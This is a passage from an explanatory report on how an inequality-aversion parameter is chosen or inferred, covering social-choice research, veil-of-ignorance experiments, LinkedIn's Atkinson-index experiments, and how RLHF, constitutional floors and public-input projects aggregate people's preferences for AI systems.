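Another approach leaves the equity parameter open and narrows the list of policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds a small set of policies containing, for every ε from 0 to infinity, at least one that reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible score. The algorithm finds the best policy near the egalitarian end and searches for how far ε can fall before that policy might no longer reach the chosen fraction. It then finds the best policy at that point and repeats the search until ε reaches 0. In a public health example with a fraction of 60%, three policies were enough.

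The earlier choice between policy A (utilities of 9, 9 and 1) and policy B (5 each) shows why this can help. B scores higher than A once ε passes about 0.71, and even at ε = 0 it reaches 79% of A's score. If a council would accept 75% of the best score at every setting, it could adopt B without agreeing on ε. If it insisted on 80%, both policies would stay on the list, and the council would still have to choose between them. Someone also has to choose the required fraction, but the council can at least see how each remaining policy affects people of different ages or levels of education.

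### Learning the parameter from past decisions

A town could also try to infer a setting from officials' past decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues study how to recover the welfare function behind such decisions, assuming that it is a power mean and that the utilities of everyone affected are known. The input can be either a welfare score that the official gives each option or the official's judgment of which of two options is better, stated directly or revealed by a choice.

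Two choices can confine ε to a fairly narrow range. If all three people count equally, an official who chooses B over A has an ε above 0.71. If the same official also prefers A to a policy that gives everyone 4, ε is below about 1.14.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove how many examples are enough to predict an official's judgements almost as well as the best power mean could. If each person's weight is known, the number of examples doesn't depend on how many people the decisions affect when the examples are scores, but grows with the logarithm of the number of people when they are comparisons. If the algorithm must also learn the weights, the number of examples is roughly proportional to the number of people times a logarithmic factor. If a quarter of the comparisons are wrong at random, the bound is about four times as high.

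These guarantees are about predictions, so the algorithm can predict well without recovering ε exactly. They also don't ensure that any power mean fits the official's choices well. If the weights are unknown, an official who chose B over A might be strongly averse to inequality, or might be a utilitarian who gives the third person more than half of the total weight.

The researchers tested their algorithm on food donations in the United States, using estimated utilities for 18 donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. They had no real official to learn from, so they simulated the welfare judgements using settings they chose themselves. In the test with comparisons, ε was 2.62. In the test with scores it was −1.72, which favours the people who already have most and which few officials would defend in public. The algorithm's estimates still approached that setting as the data improved.

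Recovering the setting behind past decisions doesn't justify it. Those decisions may reflect prejudice, lobbying or a lack of money, and an official's right to make one decision doesn't extend to every later decision by a machine. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that imitating officials raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, but they argue that using only power means reduces this risk. The restriction rules out some strange welfare functions, but it doesn't show that the official's ε was fair.

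A value recovered from past decisions may also differ from the one officials had in mind. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. They estimated how much different households gained from it, then inferred what weights would explain how the programme ranked them. Indigenous households were more likely to receive support, but they benefited so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with valuing them 11.7% less than other households. The programme's officials may never have intended this weighting, and the result depends on which outcomes and characteristics the researchers included.

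Such findings are more useful for criticizing past decisions than for imitating them. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that any prediction policy advances some social preferences, whether or not anyone has stated them. If a town learned that its past decisions implied an ε near zero, residents could dispute that number, and the council could decide whether to keep it.

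### Letting the setting depend on the situation

One value of p or ε may not suit every decision. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 when people's views are similar, and p = ∞ when minorities need special care, as with ramps for people who can't use stairs. They suggest values in between to correct for low turnout among poorer residents in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Overall turnout can also be low. For example, only about 6.5% of Paris residents voted in the city's 2023 process. But a higher p helps people with unusual answers, who may not be the people missing from the vote. Giving more weight to under-represented residents would correct for low turnout more directly.

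*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) makes the setting depend on how well off society is overall. Its main example is triage. Hospitals tend to treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but try to save as many people as possible in a crisis. On this view, inequality aversion should rise with welfare, because inequality is more acceptable when survival is at stake.

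A policy that switches between two rules according to the level of welfare can contradict itself, because each rule can lead to a level at which the policy requires the other. Suppose a hospital is utilitarian when welfare is below 0.4 and puts the worst-off first otherwise. It has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival are 0.1 and 0.5, and the ventilator would double either patient's chance. The utilitarian rule gives it to the stronger patient, which raises average survival to 0.55, so the policy requires putting the worst-off first. The worst-off-first rule gives it to the weaker patient and measures welfare by the lowest chance of survival, which is then 0.2, so the policy requires the utilitarian rule.

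Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to equal the level that the rule then produces. In their simplest version, welfare v is itself the weight on the worst-off person:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

Solving for v gives average/(1 + average − minimum). Treating the stronger patient scores 0.38 and treating the weaker one scores 0.30, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. If the weaker patient's initial chance were 40% instead of 10%, treating the stronger patient would score 0.54 and treating the weaker one 0.57, so the weaker patient would get it. A pure utilitarian would choose the stronger patient in both cases.

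This removes the contradiction, but somebody must still decide how quickly the weight on the worst-off person rises. The paper sets this weight equal to v only as an illustration and allows many other functions. It also develops the opposite principle, that society should give the worst-off more priority as conditions get worse. Under that principle, a vaccination programme might start with the most vulnerable early in a pandemic, then shift towards efficiency as immunity spreads. Both principles have consistent mathematical forms, so a hospital that wanted its setting to respond to a crisis would first have to decide whether priority for the worst-off should rise or fall as conditions get worse.

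## Experiments and surveys on which setting people choose

Any method that computes the equity parameter from people's views or puts it to a vote assumes that people have views about it. Experiments on income, health and AI assistants suggest that most people want some protection for the worst-off. How much they want is far less settled, and estimates vary with the options offered, the wording and the formula researchers fit to the answers.

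### Groups choosing an income rule

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports on 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, each group chose a rule for distributing income. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the rule, gave each member a random place in it and paid them accordingly. Since nobody knew their place in advance, the set-up resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

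The students studied four rules and could propose others:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls expected people to choose.
- Make the average income as high as possible, which the economist John Harsanyi expected.
- Make the average as high as possible, but let nobody fall below a floor that the group sets.
- Make the average as high as possible, but keep the gap between top and bottom within a limit that the group sets.

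Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 agreed. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the organisers called a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first impasse. Another five groups decided by majority. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose the floor, ten the highest average, seven the limited gap and one the highest minimum. An earlier paper on this research, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987), points out that Rawls called mixed principles such as the floor "intuitionistic", because they leave the balance between competing values to judgement.

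The groups still had to decide how high to set the floor, and their choices varied widely. The 61 groups that named a floor in dollars set it anywhere from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a median of $12,000.

| Distribution | Average income | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,750 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $19,150 | $13,000 |
| 3 | $19,850 | $14,000 |
| 4 | $18,050 | $15,000 |

A floor of $12,000 or less selects distribution 1, as would maximising the average with no floor. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3. A floor of $24,000 is unattainable, so under the instructions the group gets the distribution with the highest available floor, distribution 4, which is also Rawls's choice. Two groups could therefore agree on the principle, yet one could get distribution 1 and the other distribution 4. At least half of the 61 floors would have made no difference in this example.

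The members' general attitude to redistribution and the country they lived in explain 57% of the variation in the floors. Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat the level as the outcome of bargaining and argue that this doesn't weaken the principle's moral standing. They may be right about the principle, but someone setting an equity parameter has to choose a level, and here people's existing politics still influenced that choice behind the veil.

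A floor also doesn't correspond to any value of ε. At any finite ε above 0, a large enough gain for people with higher incomes can usually make up for a small loss at the bottom, and inequality counts at every level of income. Under a floor, no gain to others can make up for letting someone fall below a set income, and inequality above that income doesn't count. A ballot that listed only values of ε would leave out the kind of rule that three-quarters of these groups wanted.

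At the start, 57% of the students ranked the floor first and 10% ranked the highest minimum first. By the time discussion began, 119 of 414 had changed their first choice, after little more than reading about the rules and trying them out for small sums. Every member's own favourite matched the group's decision in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups, so much of the unanimity was compromise.

The framing may also have mattered. In one version, the students received a $40 credit and chose how to distribute losses from it. Five of the 16 groups in that version chose the highest average, compared with one of the 27 groups that reached agreement in the ordinary version. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected losses to make people more protective of the minimum. However, the versions ran in different mixes of places, so the difference could come from the students rather than the framing. All the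 participants were also students playing for small amounts, so the results are weak evidence of how a town would vote.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil of ignorance to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*. They recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each person harvested trees for a bonus alongside three other players, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Participants then chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players on the dense fields, or it could collect trees for the "most disadvantaged" players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others didn't.

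Most people who chose behind the veil, without knowing which field they would have, told the assistant to help the worst-off. In the second of five studies, their odds of choosing that principle were 2.6 times as high as those of people who knew their field. In the third, where participants steered a figure around a virtual orchard, the odds were 2.2 times as high. In the first study they were 9.3 times as high, but the margin of error was wide, from 2.7 to 37.6.

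The researchers think concern for fairness drives the effect more than fear of being assigned a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison overstates the role of fairness, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and "I helped the disadvantaged because it was fair" comes close to restating the choice. The effect also appeared in a study where participants knew that the other players were bots. They had no reason to be fair to bots, but helping the sparse fields still insured them in case they were assigned one.

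In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the results labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of the descriptions. The veil no longer made a statistically significant difference. With 235 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't prove that the wording caused the earlier effect. But the original descriptions weren't neutral, since one mentioned disadvantaged players and the other mentioned only trees. Describing maximising as "the best result for the group as a whole" might have won it more support.

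The list of options probably mattered even more. A majority chose the principle that favours the worst-off here, but only one group in 81 did in the income experiments. The participants and tasks differed, but so did the options. Someone who wants a high average with a guaranteed minimum can't choose that when offered only two principles, and may well pick the one that helps the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing mixed principles for this reason. Until those tests are done, their result can show only which of the two extremes people lean towards, not which value of ε between them they would choose. All of their participants lived in the United Kingdom.

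### Which compromise people prefer

*Intuitions of Compromise* tests a setting between the extremes. Its researchers asked adults in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, numbers showed how many dollars each group would save on a medical visit under each proposal.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
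|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum (ε = 0) favours proposal two, and the Nash product (ε = 1) favours proposal three. For each of four ways of presenting the numbers, the researchers collected 216 answers to scenarios where the two formulas disagree and 132 to scenarios where they agree.

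| Presentation | Chose the Nash answer | Chose the utilitarian answer | Chose the shared answer when the formulas agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Bar chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Three-dimensional chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |

People preferred the Nash answer in every version, but showing a chart raised its share by up to 22 percentage points. The bar chart raised it even though that chart gives the utilitarian answer the largest area, so the charts probably helped people understand the numbers rather than steering them. With numbers alone, only 42% found the answer that both formulas recommend, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Residents who have to judge a setting of p from a table of figures would probably struggle too.

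The wording may also have favoured the Nash product. The researchers asked for the "best compromise", which suggests that every group should get something. A question about which proposal does the most good might have led more people to choose proposal two.

The majority who chose the Nash answer don't necessarily have an ε of 1, because in the scenario above, proposal three beats proposal two at every ε above about 0.47. People also preferred the Nash product to a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to the utilitarian sum with an inequality penalty of any size. These comparisons narrow the range a little and suggest moderate inequality aversion, but they don't establish a specific ε.

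The Nash product also depends on where the organisers put zero. If every group already saves 50 dollars and the organisers list total savings instead of additional savings, proposal two becomes 51, 151 and 151, and proposal three becomes 101 for everyone. Proposal two now has the higher product, about 1.16 million to 1.03 million, although the three groups face the same choice as before. A council that adopted the Nash product because people like it would still have to decide where to put zero.

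How often the choice of formula changes the result depends on the data. The sum and the product gave different results in 17% of cases when the researchers drew the outcomes at random, in 15% of cases in a large collection of moral dilemmas with weighted values, and in only 0.7% of cases in a well-known survey about self-driving cars.

The researchers put the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the Nash answer even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler scenarios, when both formulas recommended the same proposal, it beat chance only when given the description of the Nash calculation. A model can therefore match people's choices when the formulas disagree without weighing the groups as people do. Smaller models were closer to guessing. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results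 are a poor guide to current systems. They are still a reason to test a model on both kinds of case if it will stand in for residents.

### Estimating inequality aversion directly

Other researchers have tried to measure how averse each person is to inequality. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people chosen to match the UK population by age, sex and party. The participants read about five lives, ranging from a thriving one to a life of illness, poverty and loneliness. In a medical scenario, they chose between a certain outcome for themselves and a gamble on a better or worse one. Then, acting as policymakers, they chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would improve most lives and worsen some. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't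 know how.

Excluding gambles that involved death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79% to risk in their own lives. The typical participant counted a step down in society as four times as important as a step up, and a step down in their own life as about twice as important. For 73%, the aversion to inequality was stronger than the aversion to risk.

This last result matters for the veil of ignorance, which treats a choice between societies as a gamble on one's own place. *Biases in choices about fairness* describes theoretical work in which greater risk aversion implies greater inequality aversion and vice versa, and surveys in which the two are correlated. They were also correlated in the UK survey, at 0.62, but most people were more careful with society than with themselves. A regulator who set ε from people's attitudes to personal risk would therefore set it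 too low for most of them. The comparison is imperfect because the setting also changed from a clinic to a government office, and people may think they should be careful when they act for others.

The design of the questions also affects the percentages. Each gamble started with an even chance of the worse outcome, and the chance fell to one in five, one in ten and so on until the participant accepted. Someone who refuses an even chance but would accept a 45% chance is almost neutral. But the survey had no options between 50% and 20%, so that person is scored as weighting losses about 2.2 times as heavily as gains. Nobody can score exactly neutral on a single gamble. The true share of people with a meaningful aversion to inequality could therefore be lower than 87%.

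The researchers had to choose how to combine people's answers. They calculated the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual distribution, which averages 7.45 out of 10. That level is 5.69 using the median of people's views on societal inequality and 6.53 using the mean, which takes account of how strongly people feel. Correcting for a common tendency to exaggerate small probabilities brings both figures much closer to 7.45. A government could therefore use the same people's answers to the same questions to justify quite different sacrifices for equality.

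Inequality aversion did not differ significantly by party or by position on a left–right scale. The survey could have missed differences between parties because it included only 10 supporters of the Scottish National Party and 22 Greens. A strong link with left–right position is unlikely, though, because the correlation was −0.05. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction avoid the cues that divide people over money. If so, a vote on ε might be less partisan for health or well-being than for income.

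A French survey about income supports this suggestion. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,028 people which income distribution in each of several pairs was less unequal. Here political opinions did make a significant difference. People on the far left, for example, were the most likely to agree that moving money from the richest person to the poorest reduces inequality.

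The survey also casts doubt on the scale itself. Suppose four people have incomes of 1, 2, 5 and 6, and one unit passes from the person with 5 to the person with 2. For any ε above 0, this is an improvement. But the poorest person is now further behind the next poorest, and the richest has contributed nothing. Across all the transfers from richer to poorer people in the survey, respondents said that inequality had fallen only 38% of the time, was unchanged 42% of the time and had risen 20% of the time. Many of them may have been confused, since only 448 got every test question right, but even those 448 said that inequality had fallen only 52% of the time. The question was about inequality, and someone can approve of a transfer without thinking that it reduces inequality. Still, the results give little support to the idea that everybody already has an ε that can be measured.

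Aymeric and Magdalou estimated one anyway for each of the 448. They also fitted a second formula, the extended Gini, which weights people by their rank in the distribution instead of by the size of their income. Its parameter, η (eta), is 2 for the Gini index, the most widely used measure of inequality, and larger values mean greater aversion to inequality. They tried two standard fitting algorithms, simulated annealing and BFGS.

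The table applies their estimates to the earlier choice between policy A (9, 9 and 1) and policy B (5 each). Their ε uses a reversed scale on which 1 is neutral, so the table converts it to the scale used in this report. The last two columns give the amount that, if each person received it, would be as good as policy A. Policy B is better when this amount is below 5.

| Formula | Fitting method | Median setting | Mean setting | Worth of A at the median | Worth of A at the mean |
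|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | Simulated annealing | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.33 | 5.82 | 5.78 |
| Power mean | BFGS | ε = 0.74 | ε = 0.57 | 4.93 | 5.30 |
| Extended Gini | Simulated annealing | η = 2.23 | η = 4.90 | 4.24 | 2.10 |
| Extended Gini | BFGS | η = 2.04 | η = 7.38 | 4.50 | 1.40 |

With the power mean, the median respondent prefers B when the parameter is fitted with BFGS and A under the other fitting method. The mean estimate under BFGS favours A. The extended Gini always favours B, but A looks far worse at the mean than at the median because a few respondents have very high estimates. If the alternative gave everyone 3 instead of 5, the median η would favour A, but the mean η would favour the alternative.

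There are some statistical grounds for choosing between these rows. The extended Gini fits about 70% of respondents better, and its median is close to the ordinary Gini index under both methods. With the power mean, BFGS failed to reach a solution for about a fifth of people, so simulated annealing is more reliable there. But statistical fit can't settle whether a town should follow its median resident or its mean, which is again the choice between p = 1 and p = 2, now applied to people's opinions about equality.

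### Voting on principle and voting for oneself

People behind the veil can't vote in their own interest, but residents voting on a real setting of p will often know which setting benefits them. In theory, a self-interested majority picks the setting that suits it. To test whether people actually do this, an experiment has to make them give something up to vote on principle. *Discussion and fairness in a laboratory voting experiment* describes a suitable design, in which groups choose between an equal allocation and one that gives more to members of the majority. A majority member who votes for equality gives up money, so self-interest can't explain the vote. The design also varies how the groups decide, to test whether public discussion before a majority vote makes people vote more fairly.

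After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, they looked at people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now lose by it. Among these people, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

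Part of this gap must come from who was in each group. People who knew they had a sparse field had a selfish reason to help the worst-off, so many of them probably never believed in the principle and dropped it once it no longer benefited them. The people behind the veil had no such reason. The second round was also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by keeping to a principle, yet a third still gave it up. With money at stake, the share who kept to it would likely be lower than 66%.

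Behind the veil, people were much less loyal to the principle of maximising the harvest. Only 29% of those who had chosen it and would now lose by it kept their choice. The figure for people who had known their field was 33%, about the same as for helping the worst-off. This suggests that support for a utilitarian setting could be weak among people who later lose by it, when a town most needs them to accept it.

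The veil of ignorance could still be useful in a real vote if the group collects views on procedure before anyone knows what it will be deciding, as Dietrich proposes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried something similar with 18 groups of students who would have to earn their incomes in a task they knew nothing about. Fifteen groups chose an income floor, three chose a limit on the income gap and none chose the highest average income. Unlike those students, however, people in a permanent minority can often guess how they would fare.

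### Who writes the ballot

Suppose a council asks residents to choose between "the best result for the town as a whole" and "protection for those who would lose most". Based on the evidence from the tree harvest, protection might win. If the council adds "the best overall result, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone", that option would probably win instead, and officials would then have to choose the minimum. If the council asks for a number and averages the replies, a few residents with extreme views could decide the result. An official who knew these findings could get close to a preferred setting by choosing how to ask the question and combine the replies, even if every vote were counted correctly.

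The council can limit this power by testing the question first. It could send random samples of residents versions that differ in wording, order and the list of options, and publish the results. If the same setting wins in every version, the vote is evidence of what residents want. If the winner changes between versions, residents don't yet have a settled view, and the council should either explain the options better or make the choice itself and take responsibility for it.

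Residents could also write the question, as a citizens' panel did with the energy options in Súdwest-Fryslân. A similar panel could decide what the ballot on p says, whether it includes a floor and how to turn the votes into a value of p. Someone would have to choose the panel's members, and they would need expert help to see what each version does. But they would have less to gain from a particular answer than the department that has to carry it out.

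## Deployed AI systems and who sets the rule in them

Companies rarely hold a ballot like the council's before they release a system. Many of their systems already combine the interests or opinions of very large numbers of people, and an employee has usually picked the rule, sometimes without noticing there was a choice. Researchers at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, noticed the choice, wrote the equity parameter as a number, and described a way to find it.

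### LinkedIn's inequality aversion

Websites often test a change by giving it to some users and comparing them with users who don't have it. They usually compare averages, which can hide that a change helps the busiest users and drives others away. In *Fairness Through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) therefore added a measure of inequality, the Atkinson index. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the power mean to the ordinary average, with the same ε as in the welfare formula. The index is 0 when everyone uses the site equally and rises as use becomes concentrated.

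Under one proposal for finding ε, the respondent imagines being the CEO of a company that is heading for a million sessions (visits) a week, 95% of them from the "rich" half of users and 5% from the "poor" half. Engineers could change the split to 70/30, but the total would fall. The respondent names the lowest total they would accept in exchange for that change. The answer determines ε, which is the value that makes the power mean the same in both situations.

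| Lowest total accepted | Busier half (950,000 before) | Quieter half (50,000 before) | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 900,000 | 630,000 | 270,000 | 0.22 |
| 749,000 | 524,000 | 225,000 | 0.5 |
| 476,000 | 333,000 | 143,000 | 1 |
| 226,000 | 158,000 | 68,000 | 2 |

The question suggests an answer by mentioning that the new total might be "perhaps only 900,000". Anyone who gives that answer gets an ε of about 0.22.

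It also measures a manager's aversion to inequality rather than a member's, because sessions are a business metric and the respondent is saying how much of the company's traffic they would trade for more even use. A member who finds a job after two visits may not want more visits. Saint-Jacques and colleagues refer to a "decision-maker" but don't report which value of ε LinkedIn adopted or whose answers it came from.

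They also treat a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of sessions, which is right only when the index is close to zero. With the 95/5 split and ε = 1, the index is 0.56, and a rise of 0.01 is as bad as losing about 2.3% of sessions.

These problems mattered less because LinkedIn used ε to flag experiments for review and left the decisions to people. Every month a core team picked the experiments that had most increased or reduced inequality and met the employees who had run them. If inequality had risen, the team usually recommended looking for the cause. One feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Alerts about new jobs made engagement more equal by raising it most among members with weak professional networks. Outsiders can't check the size of that effect because LinkedIn multiplied the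 published figures by a random number to keep them confidential.

The result also depends on who the calculation covers. A feature tested only on active members can narrow the gaps among them while leaving everyone else further behind, so the researchers also estimated effects on the whole site. This describes LinkedIn's practice up to February 2020, not necessarily what the company does now.

### The rule inside training from human feedback

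Language models seldom have a number like LinkedIn's ε. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts those choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. Even when annotators disagree, the reward model gives each response a single score, so the training method works as an aggregation rule even if nobody intended it to.

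Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which rule it is. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response a to response b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Under ideal conditions, a trained reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Training adjusts each response's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings must agree.

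Under the ideal conditions, the developer knows what share of the population prefers each response in every pair for a given prompt, and the reward model can give each response any score. Real developers have only a few comparisons for each prompt, and their reward models must generalise to prompts and responses that no annotator has seen, so Borda only approximates their results.

Small technical decisions can change which response wins. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 55 rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The first two rows below give Borda scores, counting a comparison between identical responses as a draw.

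| How the developer prepares the data | A | B | C | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses are equally common | 53% | 65% | 32% | B |
| C is only 5% of responses, and A and B share the rest | 53% | 50% | 24% | A |
| Each pair gets the label that most annotators chose | 2 wins | 1 win | 0 wins | A |

The annotators' opinions are the same in every row. In the first row, B wins as a compromise that nobody ranks last, although most annotators prefer A. In the second, the model that wrote the responses produced C less often, which removes most of B's easy wins. Near-copies of one response can distort the scores in a similar way. In the third, the developer replaces each split opinion with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, treating disagreement as noise. The resulting order follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses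 by the number of majority contests they win.

None of these procedures contains an ε, but they tend to favour total utility or the majority. Armstrong and Mattei found that Borda is the best scoring rule at ε = 0 when utilities are evenly spread. Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake. An annotator who finds a response slightly wordy and one who finds it dangerous each cast one vote against it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) find rules of this kind across machine learning, applied "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny".

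Developers also choose how strongly the chatbot follows the scores. In the idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is a number the developer sets. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the chatbot is equally likely to give either before training, and 55% of annotators prefer A. After training, the chatbot gives A 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 10, and 98% at β = 20. Raising β from 1 to 20 therefore cuts how often the chatbot gives the minority's preferred answer from 45% to 2%. In this example β acts much like an equity parameter, though developers also adjust it for other reasons, such as keeping the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

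Wu and Bodhwani use the term "distributional pluralism" for matching the shares of a population that hold each view, as β = 1 does here. They distinguish it from "Overton pluralism" (covering the whole range of views that people support) and "steerable pluralism" (faithfully following whichever perspective a user specifies). Any of these can let a chatbot avoid backing a single view on a contested question. They help less when the system has to act, for example by allocating a kidney. Somebody also still has to choose among the three aims.

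### Writing a floor into the training objective

A designer who wants to protect the worst-off could state that protection openly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to turn it into a training objective. They summarise a model by its "impact", a list of numbers measuring how far its choices shift each outcome feature that people care about. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, so each person's welfare and the total are also weighted sums. A limit on anyone's loss then becomes a linear constraint, which standard optimisation methods can handle.

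Suppose a chatbot must give one of two replies, X or Y. Four people prefer X, and a fifth prefers Y equally strongly. If a coin toss between the replies counts as zero welfare, always giving X is worth 0.5 to each of the four and −0.5 to the fifth. Maximising total welfare means always giving X. If the designer adds a rule that nobody may fall below −0.2, the chatbot can give X at most 70% of the time.

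The paper's main result about such limits is that each floor acts as extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here the fifth person counts four times instead of once. At that weight, every mix of X and Y has the same weighted total, so the designer still needs the floor itself to arrive at 70%.

This kind of rule is close to what most groups chose in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's income experiments, and like those groups, the designer has to decide how high to set the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several options, such as requiring that nobody end up worse off than with a model that chooses at random, or that nobody lose more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained. The strictest floor is the highest minimum that any model can reach, which is the egalitarian end of the scale.

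They tested the method on preferences they estimated for 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses. Both ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people. These results depend on the accuracy of the estimates, which describe each person's preferences with 15 features.

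Floors can also reward exaggeration. If the fifth person claimed to care twice as much about getting Y, the same floor would cut X from 70% to 60%.

In all of this, the designer states the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave who should make them to governance. They add that RLHF already involves a similar choice, because developers decide whose preferences carry weight when they choose which annotators to hire. That is a good argument for writing the floor down so that people can at least dispute it.

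### Three projects that asked the public

Developers have also invited the public to help shape how models behave. In three prominent projects, the participants decided quite different things.

| Project | Who took part | What they decided | How their answers were combined | Who chose that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project) | 1,002 adults in the United States | Which principles a chatbot should follow | Agreement rates of two opinion groups, multiplied together, with a cut-off | The researchers |
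| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four replies they preferred | A search for shared preferences, then internal review | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine (Google DeepMind) | 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, mostly in small groups | Which statement best expressed their group's view | A ranked vote in which everyone counts equally | The researchers |

### Collective Constitutional AI

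Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how members of the public helped write such a list. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. After they removed duplicate, offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

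They chose among these using a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The score multiplies the share of one group that agrees with a statement by the share of the other group that does. This is the Nash product, or ε = 1, with the two groups in place of two people.

The formula can rank a less popular statement above a more popular one. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 72% in the smaller has 89% support overall but scores 0.71. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second, less popular statement would enter the constitution.

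*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement's score was the product of its estimated support in the two groups. That product can't exceed the smaller share, so every statement that passed had estimated support of at least 72% in each group. The smaller group could therefore block a principle, but a minority spread across both groups could not. If a tenth of each group had a disability and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would score 0.81 and pass.

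The formula probably made little difference to most statements, because participants largely agreed. The median score was 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% support in each group if both groups supported the statement equally. The choice of formula and cut-off mattered most for statements that scored near the cut-off and for the few that divided people sharply.

The researchers took the cut-off from Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and accepted public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 ideas too. They did this partly so that the unmodified training method would be likely to work. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it meant that the number of ideas in a company document determined how much agreement a public principle needed.

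Participants voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues left any trade-offs between principles to the model. One public principle asked for clear and concise answers, while others asked for balanced information on all sides. When a balanced answer would have to be long, the votes don't determine which principle takes priority. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally that a constitution only moves the aggregation problem to the level of principles.

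### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey that compared the document with public opinion. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant received 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and explained the rankings.

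A model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. That average doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement came mainly from particular groups of people. The disagreement clustered around political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

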